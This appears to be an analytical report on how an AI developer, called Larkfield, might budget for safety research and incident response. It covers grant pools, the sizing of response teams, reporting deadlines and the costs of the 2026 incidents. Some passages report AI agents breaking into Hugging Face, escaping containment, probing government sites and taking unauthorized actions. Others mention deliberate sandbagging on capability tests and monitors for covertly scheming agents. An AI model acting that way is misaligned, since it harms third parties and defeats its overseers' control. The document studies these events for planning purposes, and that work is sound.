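Several public and private funders have set up funds for outside researchers. The largest of those described here is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute announced in July 2025 with over £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI says its contribution doesn't influence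 which projects receive grants.

*Strengthening AI Resilience* describes 20 seed grants that the same institute has awarded for protecting critical infrastructure and other systems that society relies on. The AI Safety Fund has given more than 5 million dollars to 11 recipients (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors for AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, similar to what Larkfield's researchers want to do.

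A university consortium led by the University of Maryland comes closest to funding in stages. Its seed grants should produce preliminary results that help the researchers compete for larger outside funding (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*).

| Pool | Total | Size of each grant | Awards reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025 and 2026 | £27 million | Up to £1 million | 60 projects in the first round, with a second planned |
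| AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants | Up to £4 million, if every grant was the maximum | Up to £200,000 | 20 projects |
| AI Safety Fund | More than 5 million dollars in one round | About 450,000 dollars on average | 11 recipients |
| University of Maryland consortium, August 2026 | Just over 515,000 dollars | 40,000 to 160,000 dollars | 5 projects |
| Thinking Machines Lab, August 2026 | Not stated | Up to 50,000 dollars in computing credits | None yet at the launch |

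These announcements list the winners and the amounts awarded, but not how many grants led to a method that anyone uses. It is too early to expect such results from the 2026 awards. The pools show that funders can award small sums for safety research, which is much weaker evidence than a record of successful projects.

A first application for funding can take little time. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for work on AI governance, offered around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The first application should take under an hour, and applicants should have a final decision within eight weeks. A hundred such applications would take at most 100 hours of work. At FEMA's average of 375 hours each, they would take 37,500 hours, or about 18 years for one person working full time. However, Astralis asks for less evidence, and the applicants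 it likes will have more to do later.

### Too many projects for too few researchers

Small grants can spread researchers across many short projects. At Larkfield's staff costs, 100,000 dollars pays for one researcher for four months or a team of three for about six weeks. That is enough for a quick experiment, but someone who changes projects three times a year may never get far with a hard problem.

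Suppose Larkfield has six safety researchers. Each project has a 2 percent chance of success with one researcher, 10 percent with three and 15 percent with all six. Six one-person projects would produce 0.12 successes on average, one six-person project 0.15, and two three-person projects 0.20. The objection is right about the six separate projects, but that doesn't mean everyone should work on the same one. Larkfield should estimate the smallest team that can give an idea a fair test, and start a new project only when it can staff one.

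The objection is weaker when a pool brings in new people. The Alignment Project's research covers economics, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, and many specialists in those fields would otherwise not be working on AI safety. They still need advice from people who know how current models behave, and those people are scarce. If each of Larkfield's six researchers spent half a day a week advising an outside project, the company would give up 10 percent of its research time to support six projects.

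## Budgeting for incident response

Larkfield can start a research project small and enlarge it if the results are good. Incident response is harder to build up in stages, because the company needs most of it within hours of an incident, and some of it, such as logs, has to exist before the incident begins.

### What to pay for before anything happens

An incident budget has two parts, standing capacity and a reserve. The company pays for standing capacity all year, whether or not anything goes wrong. Managers approve the reserve in advance, so the incident team can spend it without writing a new proposal.

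| Item | Standing capacity | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| People on call | Enough staff to answer at any hour | Overtime and temporary help |
| Logs | Recording and storing what agents do | Extra people and software to search the records |
| Means of stopping a system | Controls that halt a model, and regular tests of them | Rebuilding whatever the team had to shut down |
| Outside investigators | A contract that settles price and access | Their fees |
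| Notification | A current list of contacts and draft notices | Lawyers, and compensation for those affected |
| Spare computing | A rule on which work gives up its chips first | Renting more chips |

A reserve can't replace standing capacity, because logs that weren't recorded at the time can't be bought later. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that OpenAI had searched over 7 billion logs by early August to find out what its agents had done. The search and related work took 3 million GPU-hours. OpenAI's first alert had come 17 days earlier, so the work used the equivalent of more than 7,000 chips running day and night. Hardly any company would keep that many chips idle in case of an incident, which is why the rule on who gives up computing matters.

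Having someone awake and at work at all hours takes 168 hours of staff time a week, which requires about five employees once holidays and sickness are included. At Larkfield's average staff cost, five employees cost 1.5 million dollars a year, half of what the incident team has asked for. Having staff take turns being on call at home would be cheaper, provided that they can stop a model from there.

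OpenAI now expects its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The safety, security and research teams should then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The controls for pausing a model need testing too. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September. Larkfield could include a real shutdown of a running model in its regular exercises.

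### Why the average is the wrong size

The 3 million dollars that Larkfield's team wants would pay for only a small response team, so this example uses a larger developer that has two serious incidents a quarter on average. Each place on its response team costs 1 million dollars a quarter and is enough to handle one incident in that time. Each incident beyond the team's capacity costs 10 million.

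A manager who plans for the average would pay for two places and expect to handle everything. But if incidents occur independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the number in a quarter follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of m, the probability of exactly k incidents is

probability of k incidents = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is k multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1 (0! counts as 1). With an average of two, the probability is 14 percent for no incidents, 27 percent for one, 27 percent for two, 18 percent for three, 9 percent for four and 5 percent for five or more. A team of two will therefore have too many incidents in about a third of all quarters.

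| Places | Cost of the places | Average number of unhandled incidents | Cost of unhandled incidents | Expected total per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million dollars | 0.54 | 5.4 million dollars | 7.4 million dollars |
| 3 | 3 million dollars | 0.22 | 2.2 million dollars | 5.2 million dollars |
| 4 | 4 million dollars | 0.075 | 0.75 million dollars | 4.75 million dollars |
| 5 | 5 million dollars | 0.02 | 0.2 million dollars | 5.2 million dollars |

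The cheapest team has four places, twice the average forecast of two incidents. Even though that forecast is correct, the manager loses about 2.7 million dollars a quarter by sizing the team to match it.

The company can find the best size without a table by working out how likely it is to need one more place. The fourth place is useful only in quarters with at least four incidents, which happen 14 percent of the time. Since an unhandled incident costs 10 million dollars, the fourth place saves 1.4 million on average and costs 1 million. A fifth would save only 0.5 million, so the company should stop at four. If an unhandled incident cost 100 million, the best team would have six places. At 3 million it would have two, so planning for the average would do no harm.

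A team of the right size will look too big. On average, fewer than half of its four places are in use, and it needs all four in only one quarter in seven. A finance department that judges the team by how busy it is will cut it. The team can use its spare time productively, by running exercises and repairing the weaknesses that earlier incidents exposed.

### When incidents arrive together

The Poisson distribution assumes that one incident doesn't make another more likely. Suppose instead that four out of five quarters are calm, averaging one incident, and the other is bad, averaging six. The overall average is still two, but the best team now has six places, and the expected total rises to 7.9 million dollars a quarter. With four places, the expected total would be 8.5 million.

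A company doesn't always need a bigger team when incidents bunch together. If incidents always came in pairs, with one pair a quarter on average, the company would do best to keep four places, although its expected total would rise to 6.1 million. Extra places would save a lot in a bad quarter, but the company would need them too rarely to justify their cost.

The incidents of 2026 came to light within two months of each other. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. The incidents themselves were more spread out, as Google's happened in May. One company's disclosure can lead others to search their own records. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. The date of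 discovery matters most to a response team because that is when its work starts.

A reserve can reduce the number of permanent places. In the earlier example with a steady average of two incidents, suppose an outside firm will take any incident the team can't, for 2 million dollars. The firm starts more slowly, which adds 2 million in damage, so each extra incident costs 4 million instead of 10 million. The best team then has three places, and the expected total cost falls from 4.75 million to 3.9 million. A reserve of 4 million would cover the firm's fees for two extra incidents, which is enough in 98 percent of quarters.

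This works only if the firm is available. When several developers discover incidents in the same fortnight, they may all call the same few investigators, so the contract should guarantee a response time.

### Reporting deadlines

The law sets a minimum for some incident response capacity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets the deadlines in days, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

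| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

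The Californian deadlines run from the day the developer discovers the incident, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. In an analysis written before the governor signed the bill, the California State Assembly counted the 15 days from the incident itself, which would have been much stricter. The National Law Review gives the same two periods. In Europe, the deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Under the AI Act as passed, the European Commission could begin fining these developers in August 2026.

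A first report to California is short. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it covers what happened, when, and whether the incident involved the use of a frontier model. A company can write it before finishing its investigation. OpenAI published its full technical report on Hugging Face 38 days after its first alert. To file the first report, a company needs someone who can recognise a reportable incident, even on a Sunday, and a lawyer and a senior manager who can be reached that day.

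Reports can also overlap. If a developer discovers an average of two incidents a quarter, independently of each other, it has a 28 percent chance of discovering another within 15 days after each one. A company with only one person who knows how to write these reports should therefore train a second.

The deadlines put little pressure on a company to look for incidents, because they may never start for a developer that never reads its logs. According to a summary of Anthropic's answers from Rep. Casar's office, the earliest of the company's incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Some serious incidents may also fall outside the Californian definition. Davis Wright Tremaine lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in at another company that injures nobody would not qualify on that ground. Larkfield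 should therefore assume that a budget based on the legal minimum covers only paperwork, and work out separately what it needs for detection and containment.

### What the 2026 incidents cost

OpenAI has described its response to the Hugging Face breach in some detail, but has put a price on almost none of it.

| Cost to OpenAI | What is known | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the investigation | 3 million GPU-hours by 5 August | 4 to 15 million dollars, by outside experts' estimate |
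| Pause in training its latest models for release | Two weeks | Unknown |
| Delay to its largest planned training run | Restarted on 28 August | Unknown |
| Staff moved to security, safety and alignment | Number not disclosed | Unknown |
| Additional monitoring | About 20 percent of the computing it monitors | Unknown, and continuing |
| Hugging Face's request for compensation | 100 million dollars' worth of computing | Not agreed in July |

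The pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI also stopped its most capable models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI says the new security standards required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company redirected staff and brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research investigated separately. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

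The only dollar estimate, $4 million to $15 million, came from three infrastructure experts whom Forlini consulted. It depends on which chips OpenAI used, and she warns that the company may have taken the computing from its existing research budget. In that case, OpenAI's total spending would not have risen, but other research would have lost 3 million GPU-hours. Nobody outside the company can say whether the delays cost more than the investigation, though a two-week pause in training at a company of that size could easily cost more.

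The breach was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI had also found that Astra, a model not involved in the breach, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Some of the cost would therefore have arisen without any incident. In September, OpenAI paused development for the second time in three months (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

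Only the monitoring cost will recur every year. The 20 percent is a share of the inference computing being monitored, which is the computing that models use to produce their output. OpenAI says the cost varies a lot between types of work. If Larkfield spent 5 million dollars a year on computing for its riskiest tests and training runs, monitoring them at that rate would cost another million a year.

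Hugging Face's claim could exceed all the other costs of the incident that have been priced. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for computing and for complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A company that reserves money only for investigators and chips would be unprepared for a claim like this.

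Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its former work, and most had done so by early summer.

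The move came before Anthropic found its incidents in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions it while covering the company's response to the incidents, so a reader could easily mistake it for part of that response. Fortune (2026) also dates the move to April.

After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some had still not resumed at the end of August. Anthropic hasn't said what the delayed features, the reassigned staff or the paused training cost.

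### Moving people in an emergency

Larkfield already handles incidents by taking engineers off the product. Suppose a serious incident costs it 0.5 million dollars a day until somebody contains it. A permanent team that knows the systems needs two days, while engineers who have to learn as they go need ten. Moving them also delays a product release, which costs 2 million. (Their pay isn't an extra cost, because Larkfield would have paid them anyway.)

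| | Permanent team | Emergency reassignment |
|---|---|---|
| Damage before containment | 1 million dollars | 5 million dollars |
| Cost of delayed product work | 0 | 2 million dollars |
| Total for each incident | 1 million dollars | 7 million dollars |
| Net yearly cost without an incident | 2 million dollars | 0 |

The team saves 6 million dollars per serious incident and costs 2 million a year, after subtracting the value of the engineers' time it frees from smaller incidents. It pays for itself if Larkfield expects a serious incident more than once every three years. A company with good reason to expect one only every ten years would do better to keep the logs and the off switch, run rehearsals with a few engineers, and accept the delay when an incident happens.

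Reassignment's one real strength is scale. No developer is likely to keep 150 spare engineers on its response team, and Anthropic found that many within the company. Its criteria for releasing teams are worth copying, since managers will otherwise pull their people back as soon as the pressure drops. But the effort took months, and Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where its July incidents came from. The engineers' normal work also went undone.

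Anthropic told Axios that it later paused some training to give itself time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. A company that had installed the monitoring earlier could have kept more of its training running.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for exactly this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and the next incident may look different.

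More spending wouldn't have fixed every weakness. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. Such rules cost very little compared with adding another person to a response team.

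### Why spending rises after an incident

An incident is evidence about risk, so even a company that had judged the risk sensibly should raise its estimate afterwards. Critics often conclude from increased safety spending after an incident that the company spent too little before. They may be right, but the increase alone does not prove it.

Suppose Larkfield doesn't know whether its agents are fairly safe, with a 2 percent yearly chance of a serious incident, or dangerous, with a 20 percent chance. It thinks they are four times as likely to be fairly safe, so its overall estimate is 5.6 percent. If a serious incident then happens, the probability that the agents are dangerous rises from 20 to 71 percent, because dangerous agents are ten times as likely to cause one. The overall estimate rises to about 15 percent, so Larkfield has reason to pay almost three times as much for the same safeguard,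 even though its first estimate was reasonable. A year without a serious incident would have lowered the estimate only to about 5 percent.

People can also overreact to a recent breach. In the 1974 paper that described anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman observed that people judge an event more likely when they can easily recall an example. A budget written in the month after a breach may therefore be too high, and it then becomes the anchor for the following year.

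The 2026 incidents provide evidence for both explanations. Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, so it learned something new from the incidents. But it concedes that its evaluations had relied largely on a single layer of defence. A company can recognise that weakness before an incident, and some of the remedies were fairly cheap, such as checking that a test environment was sealed.

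OpenAI seems to have misjudged where the danger lay. Before the breach, it monitored the internal use of its best models and many of its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but it didn't run those monitors on the evaluations that went wrong. Nothing OpenAI has published indicates that last year's budget or a single-number forecast was to blame.

Anthropic's April effort shows that companies sometimes act before a disaster. The company moved the 150 engineers because it expected its defences to fall behind as models became more capable and agents more numerous. It had no publicly known incident of its own at the time, though it later said the first one happened that same month.

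Spending may also rise because an incident has become more expensive, even if it is no more likely. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). After July, customers and politicians were watching, so the same breach would probably have cost a developer more in September than in May.

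Larkfield can tell these explanations apart more easily if it records its estimated probability and loss for each type of incident, and the safeguards it rejected, before an incident happens. Afterwards, it can check whether a rejected safeguard was already worth its cost on the old estimates. If it was, rejecting it was a mistake. If the safeguard is worth its cost only on estimates that changed because of the incident, the earlier decision may have been fair.

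## Setting the total and choosing a rule for it

Larkfield already spends 6.3 million dollars a year on safety staff and computing. Its four new requests come to another 8.5 million, counting the larger monitoring pilot. Nobody has yet decided how large the total should be or how it should change next year.

A company can set the total in four ways. It can approve projects one by one and add up their costs, fix a percentage, tie spending to what its models can do, or cap the risk and spend whatever is needed to stay under the cap.

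| Rule | Example at Larkfield | Effect of poor forecasts | Anchor it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up approved projects | All four requests pass, so the total is 14.8 million dollars | The total includes every error in the estimates, and a danger that nobody proposed to work on gets nothing | This year's total |
| Fix a percentage | 5 percent of all spending, or 10 million dollars | None, but the total also ignores good forecasts | The percentage |
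| Tie spending to capability | 5 percent of spending until agents can finish a day's work unaided, then 10 percent | Small, but the link between the test and the danger is a guess | The score that triggers the increase |
| Cap the risk | Whatever keeps the yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident below 0.5 percent | Large, because the total depends directly on the estimated risk | The cap |

A fixed percentage ties safety spending to the company's size rather than to the danger. If Larkfield's sales collapsed and its total spending fell from 200 million dollars to 120 million, its safety budget would fall from 10 million to 6 million, even if its agents were as dangerous as before.

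Tying safety spending to capability test scores gives a company a reason to keep those scores low. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, warns that companies might make their models underperform on purpose. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing how the company trained it.

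Meeting a risk cap can cost almost any amount. Larkfield puts the yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident at 2 percent, so reaching 0.5 percent means halving that chance twice. If each halving costs 4 million dollars, Larkfield needs another 8 million. If each costs 10 million, it needs all 20 million of its uncommitted money. If no safeguard it can buy lowers the risk enough, it has to delay or withdraw the model. A cap therefore works only if the people who set it can also stop a release.

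### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

The best-known percentage comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). The company set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

The words "secured to date" limit the promise to the computing OpenAI had in July 2023, and developers' computing grows fast. The wording also doesn't specify how to spread the 20 percent over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the computing in the fourth year.

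Suppose the company's computing triples every year. The promise then shrinks as follows, as a share of what the company has in each year:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the first-year capacity, every year | 20 percent | 6.7 percent | 2.2 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 5 percent of the first-year capacity, every year | 5 percent | 1.7 percent | 0.6 percent | 0.2 percent |
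| 2 percent of the first-year capacity for three years, then 14 percent | 2 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.5 percent |

Even on the most generous reading, the team would get less than 1 percent of the company's computing capacity in the fourth year. If the company instead promised 20 percent of its capacity each year, the team would get 27 times as much in the fourth year.

The team apparently received far less than 20 percent early on. Half a dozen people who knew its work told Kahn anonymously that it got its computing through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, that its total never came close to 20 percent, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more between budget rounds. Most said the problem grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.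 It disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members, in May 2024.

Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker report that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

These reports show that the team could not plan around the promise, though they don't prove that OpenAI broke its literal terms. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could still have given most of the computing at the end.

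In 2024 five American senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI*, also asked what percentage of computing went to safety research, but only if the answer was no. OpenAI answered yes, so it did not have to give the percentage. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, signed the reply, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI maintained that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not one team.

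The original announcement supports part of this reply. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI promised the computing for "superintelligence alignment", and described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safe. Counting that existing work towards the 20 percent would be a very loose reading of the promise.

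Later versions of the commitment also omitted that it covered only computing already secured. In a post that NDTV quotes, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". A reader could easily take that to mean a fifth of all the computing OpenAI owns.

Larkfield could avoid most of this confusion by promising at least 5 percent of the GPU-hours it uses each quarter to jobs that its log lists only as safety work. That wording specifies the total, the period and the kind of work, and the total grows with the company.

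### A limit from computer security

A company might at least want an upper limit on its safety budget. Two accounting professors, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, worked one out for computer security in 2002. They found that, under certain conditions, a company should never spend more than about 37 percent of the loss it expects if it does nothing.

The simplest case shows where the number comes from. Suppose the expected loss without protection is L, and each extra dollar of spending removes the same fraction k of whatever expected loss remains. A company that spends z then faces a total cost of

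total cost = L × e^(−kz) + z

The total is lowest when the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected loss, which happens at z = ln(kL) / k. The best spending as a share of the expected loss is therefore ln(kL) / (kL), which never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent.

The quantity kL is the loss that the first dollar prevents. If kL is below 1, the company should spend nothing. If the first dollar prevents 2.72 dollars of loss, the company should spend the full 37 percent. If it prevents 10 dollars, the best share falls to 23 percent, because less spending is needed to remove most of the danger. The 37 percent is a maximum, so a company that treats it as a target will usually spend too much.

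Larkfield expects to lose 23 million dollars a year from the two incidents that its monitoring pilot should help prevent (15 percent of 20 million plus 2 percent of 1 billion). The limit on spending to prevent them would be about 8.5 million. If Larkfield counted only the 400 million dollars of the larger loss that it would bear itself, the expected loss would fall to 11 million and the limit to 4 million.

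Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee the limit. Gordon and Loeb proved it for two families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach, but it fails for some others. For instance, if each dollar prevented $1.10 of loss until no danger remained, the company should spend 91 percent of the expected loss. The model also assumes one decision, a known loss, and a company that cares only about average outcomes. Gordon and Loeb did not intend it for catastrophic losses, which matter most to an AI developer.

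### What a whole country might spend

Economists have also tried to set a total for spending against catastrophic losses, but for a society rather than a company. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asked what share of national income people should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. His March 2025 draft uses a curve like the one above, except that spending can remove only part of the risk.

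| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without any spending | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent |
| Part of the risk that spending could remove | Half | None to all |
| Share of that part removed by spending one year's GDP | Half | 0 to 99 percent |
| Value of a life | 10 million dollars | 5 to 15 million dollars |
| Time until the danger arrives | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |

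With the baseline inputs, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges. The optimal share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These figures are all calculated without placing any value on future generations.

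However, the baseline answer does not fit the draft's own numbers. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP, more than twice the loss it could prevent. Jones appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up.

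If ten years of spending are counted on both sides, the best amount at a 1 percent risk would be zero. Valuing one future generation, as Jones does in a variant, would raise it to between 2 and 3 percent of GDP. Without valuing that generation, a 5 percent risk would justify spending about 8 percent of GDP a year, and a 10 percent risk about 16 percent. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. His case for large spending may still hold, but it needs a much higher risk than the 1 percent he presents as cautious.

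Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude, using a different model, that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety. They mainly ask how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to avoid the danger. That amount is an upper limit on the budget, since the right budget also depends on how much danger the money removes.

An AI developer can't use either result as its safety share. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly 30 times what Anthropic seems to have spent on everything in 2025. The models do give governments a reason to pay for some safety work themselves, or to make companies pay for harm they would otherwise ignore.

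### Capping the risk

The AI Futures Project prefers a risk cap if regulators can make it work. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might allow each company a 1 percent chance per month. The group admits this is an enormous risk and contrasts it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 17 months, the chance of a takeover would be about 40 percent.

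Its argument for the cap is that a fixed share of computing slows development mostly while models are still fairly weak, but the danger is greatest later. A cap also rewards a company for using a safer design or withdrawing a misbehaving model. However, assessors may be wrong, companies will press them for low estimates, and a monthly cap gives companies little reason to fund research that won't be useful until years later.

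In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studied whether a government could promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. The answer depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

His example covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. That period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the government accepts at most 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months under the paper's central assumption, so the whole task would take about 17 months.

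If safety research were only half as productive, the same task would take about 34 months. The government could then not keep both promises however it divided the computing, and would have to accept more danger or a longer delay. It can keep both only if productivity is at least 57 percent of the central assumption.

A company could satisfy both by putting all its computing into safety research first and then developing its models along the original path. This works in the model because the company's computing quadruples in a year, so research that needed half of it at the start needs only an eighth a year later, which leaves more for safety.

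In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, even at the lowest productivity at which both promises hold. Customers go without the services for the first two years and lose 13 percent of the services' value over five years. Under the central assumption, a version with smaller losses needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value.

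These results are more useful for understanding the choice between a fixed percentage and a cap on risk than for predicting any real risk. A company that spends a fixed percentage on safety knows when its next model will arrive but not how dangerous it will be. If it sets a cap instead, it can control the danger, provided somebody can measure it, but it can't know how long development will take.

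### Taking the computing from customers or from research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra computing for safety from customers with taking it from research that makes models more capable. It starts from a company that uses 50 percent of its computing for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers.

Taking computing from capability research delays new models, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also makes customers wait for better models and keeps existing models, which carry some danger too, in use for longer.

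In the baseline, customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months. The best timing spends more of the safety computing early, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. Catastrophe then becomes less likely:

| Assumed chance at full speed | Chance with more safety computing |
|---|---|
| 75 percent | 51 percent |
| 25 percent | 14 percent |

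The model adds up the monthly danger to a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The extra safety computing removes just under half of H whichever starting figure one chooses. The final chances in the two rows, 51% and 14%, differ because somebody guessed a starting chance of 75% in one and 25% in the other.

The choice between customers and research depends on other guesses, though not on that one. If the company could hand its research computing to customers as soon as development finished, delay would do the company a lot of harm, and customers should give up the computing. If customers could use less than about 64 percent of all computing afterwards, capability research should give it up instead. The same applies to a company that devotes more than 64 percent of its computing to research. Gan notes that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent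 of its computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers, so at that company research should probably give up the computing.

The two papers share most of their uncertain inputs. The 75 percent and the 18 months both come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan fitted the effect of safety research to that group's judgements. Agreement between the papers and the AI Futures Project is therefore weak evidence for any of the numbers.

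A company can also pay for safety out of its profits. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the extra computing. (This 20 percent is a share of the work being monitored and has nothing to do with the 2023 pledge.)

### Decisions and proposals in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved from teams that train and run the models.

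That is a large shift compared with the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at Anthropic in March, though the company called that count much too low. Calculating the new safety share requires knowing how many people now work there, how many already worked on safety, and how long the transfers will last.

Anthropic's delay follows something close to a risk cap. Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company had raised the standards it must meet before training, and Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes him as promising to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" by January. This condition is better than a fixed six-week delay, which may be too short. But Anthropic decides for itself when it is satisfied, and outsiders can't check that against a published number.

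Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop more powerful ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. He described the postponed releases as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A safety budget that lists only salaries and computing would omit this cost.

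The AI Futures Project's proposals include a much larger fixed share. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, a company would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise as regulators learned how to enforce it.

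Anthropic's 6 percent was a share of R&D computing only. If R&D still took about 60 percent of the company's computing, as in 2025, that was less than 4 percent of the total. The proposed quarter of all computing would then be roughly seven times as much.

The 25 percent figure is an example, not the result of a calculation. The group describes its ideas as tentative and says it spent most of a week on them. Other published proposals use equally round numbers. In a 2024 article, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of the money for AI R&D to be spent on safety and ethical use. Numbers like these can become anchors long before anyone has shown that they are right.

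The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not set a spending figure. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree that their management will ensure the people responsible for managing severe risks get appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing. They also agree to set criteria for acceptable risk and to go ahead with a model only if it meets them.

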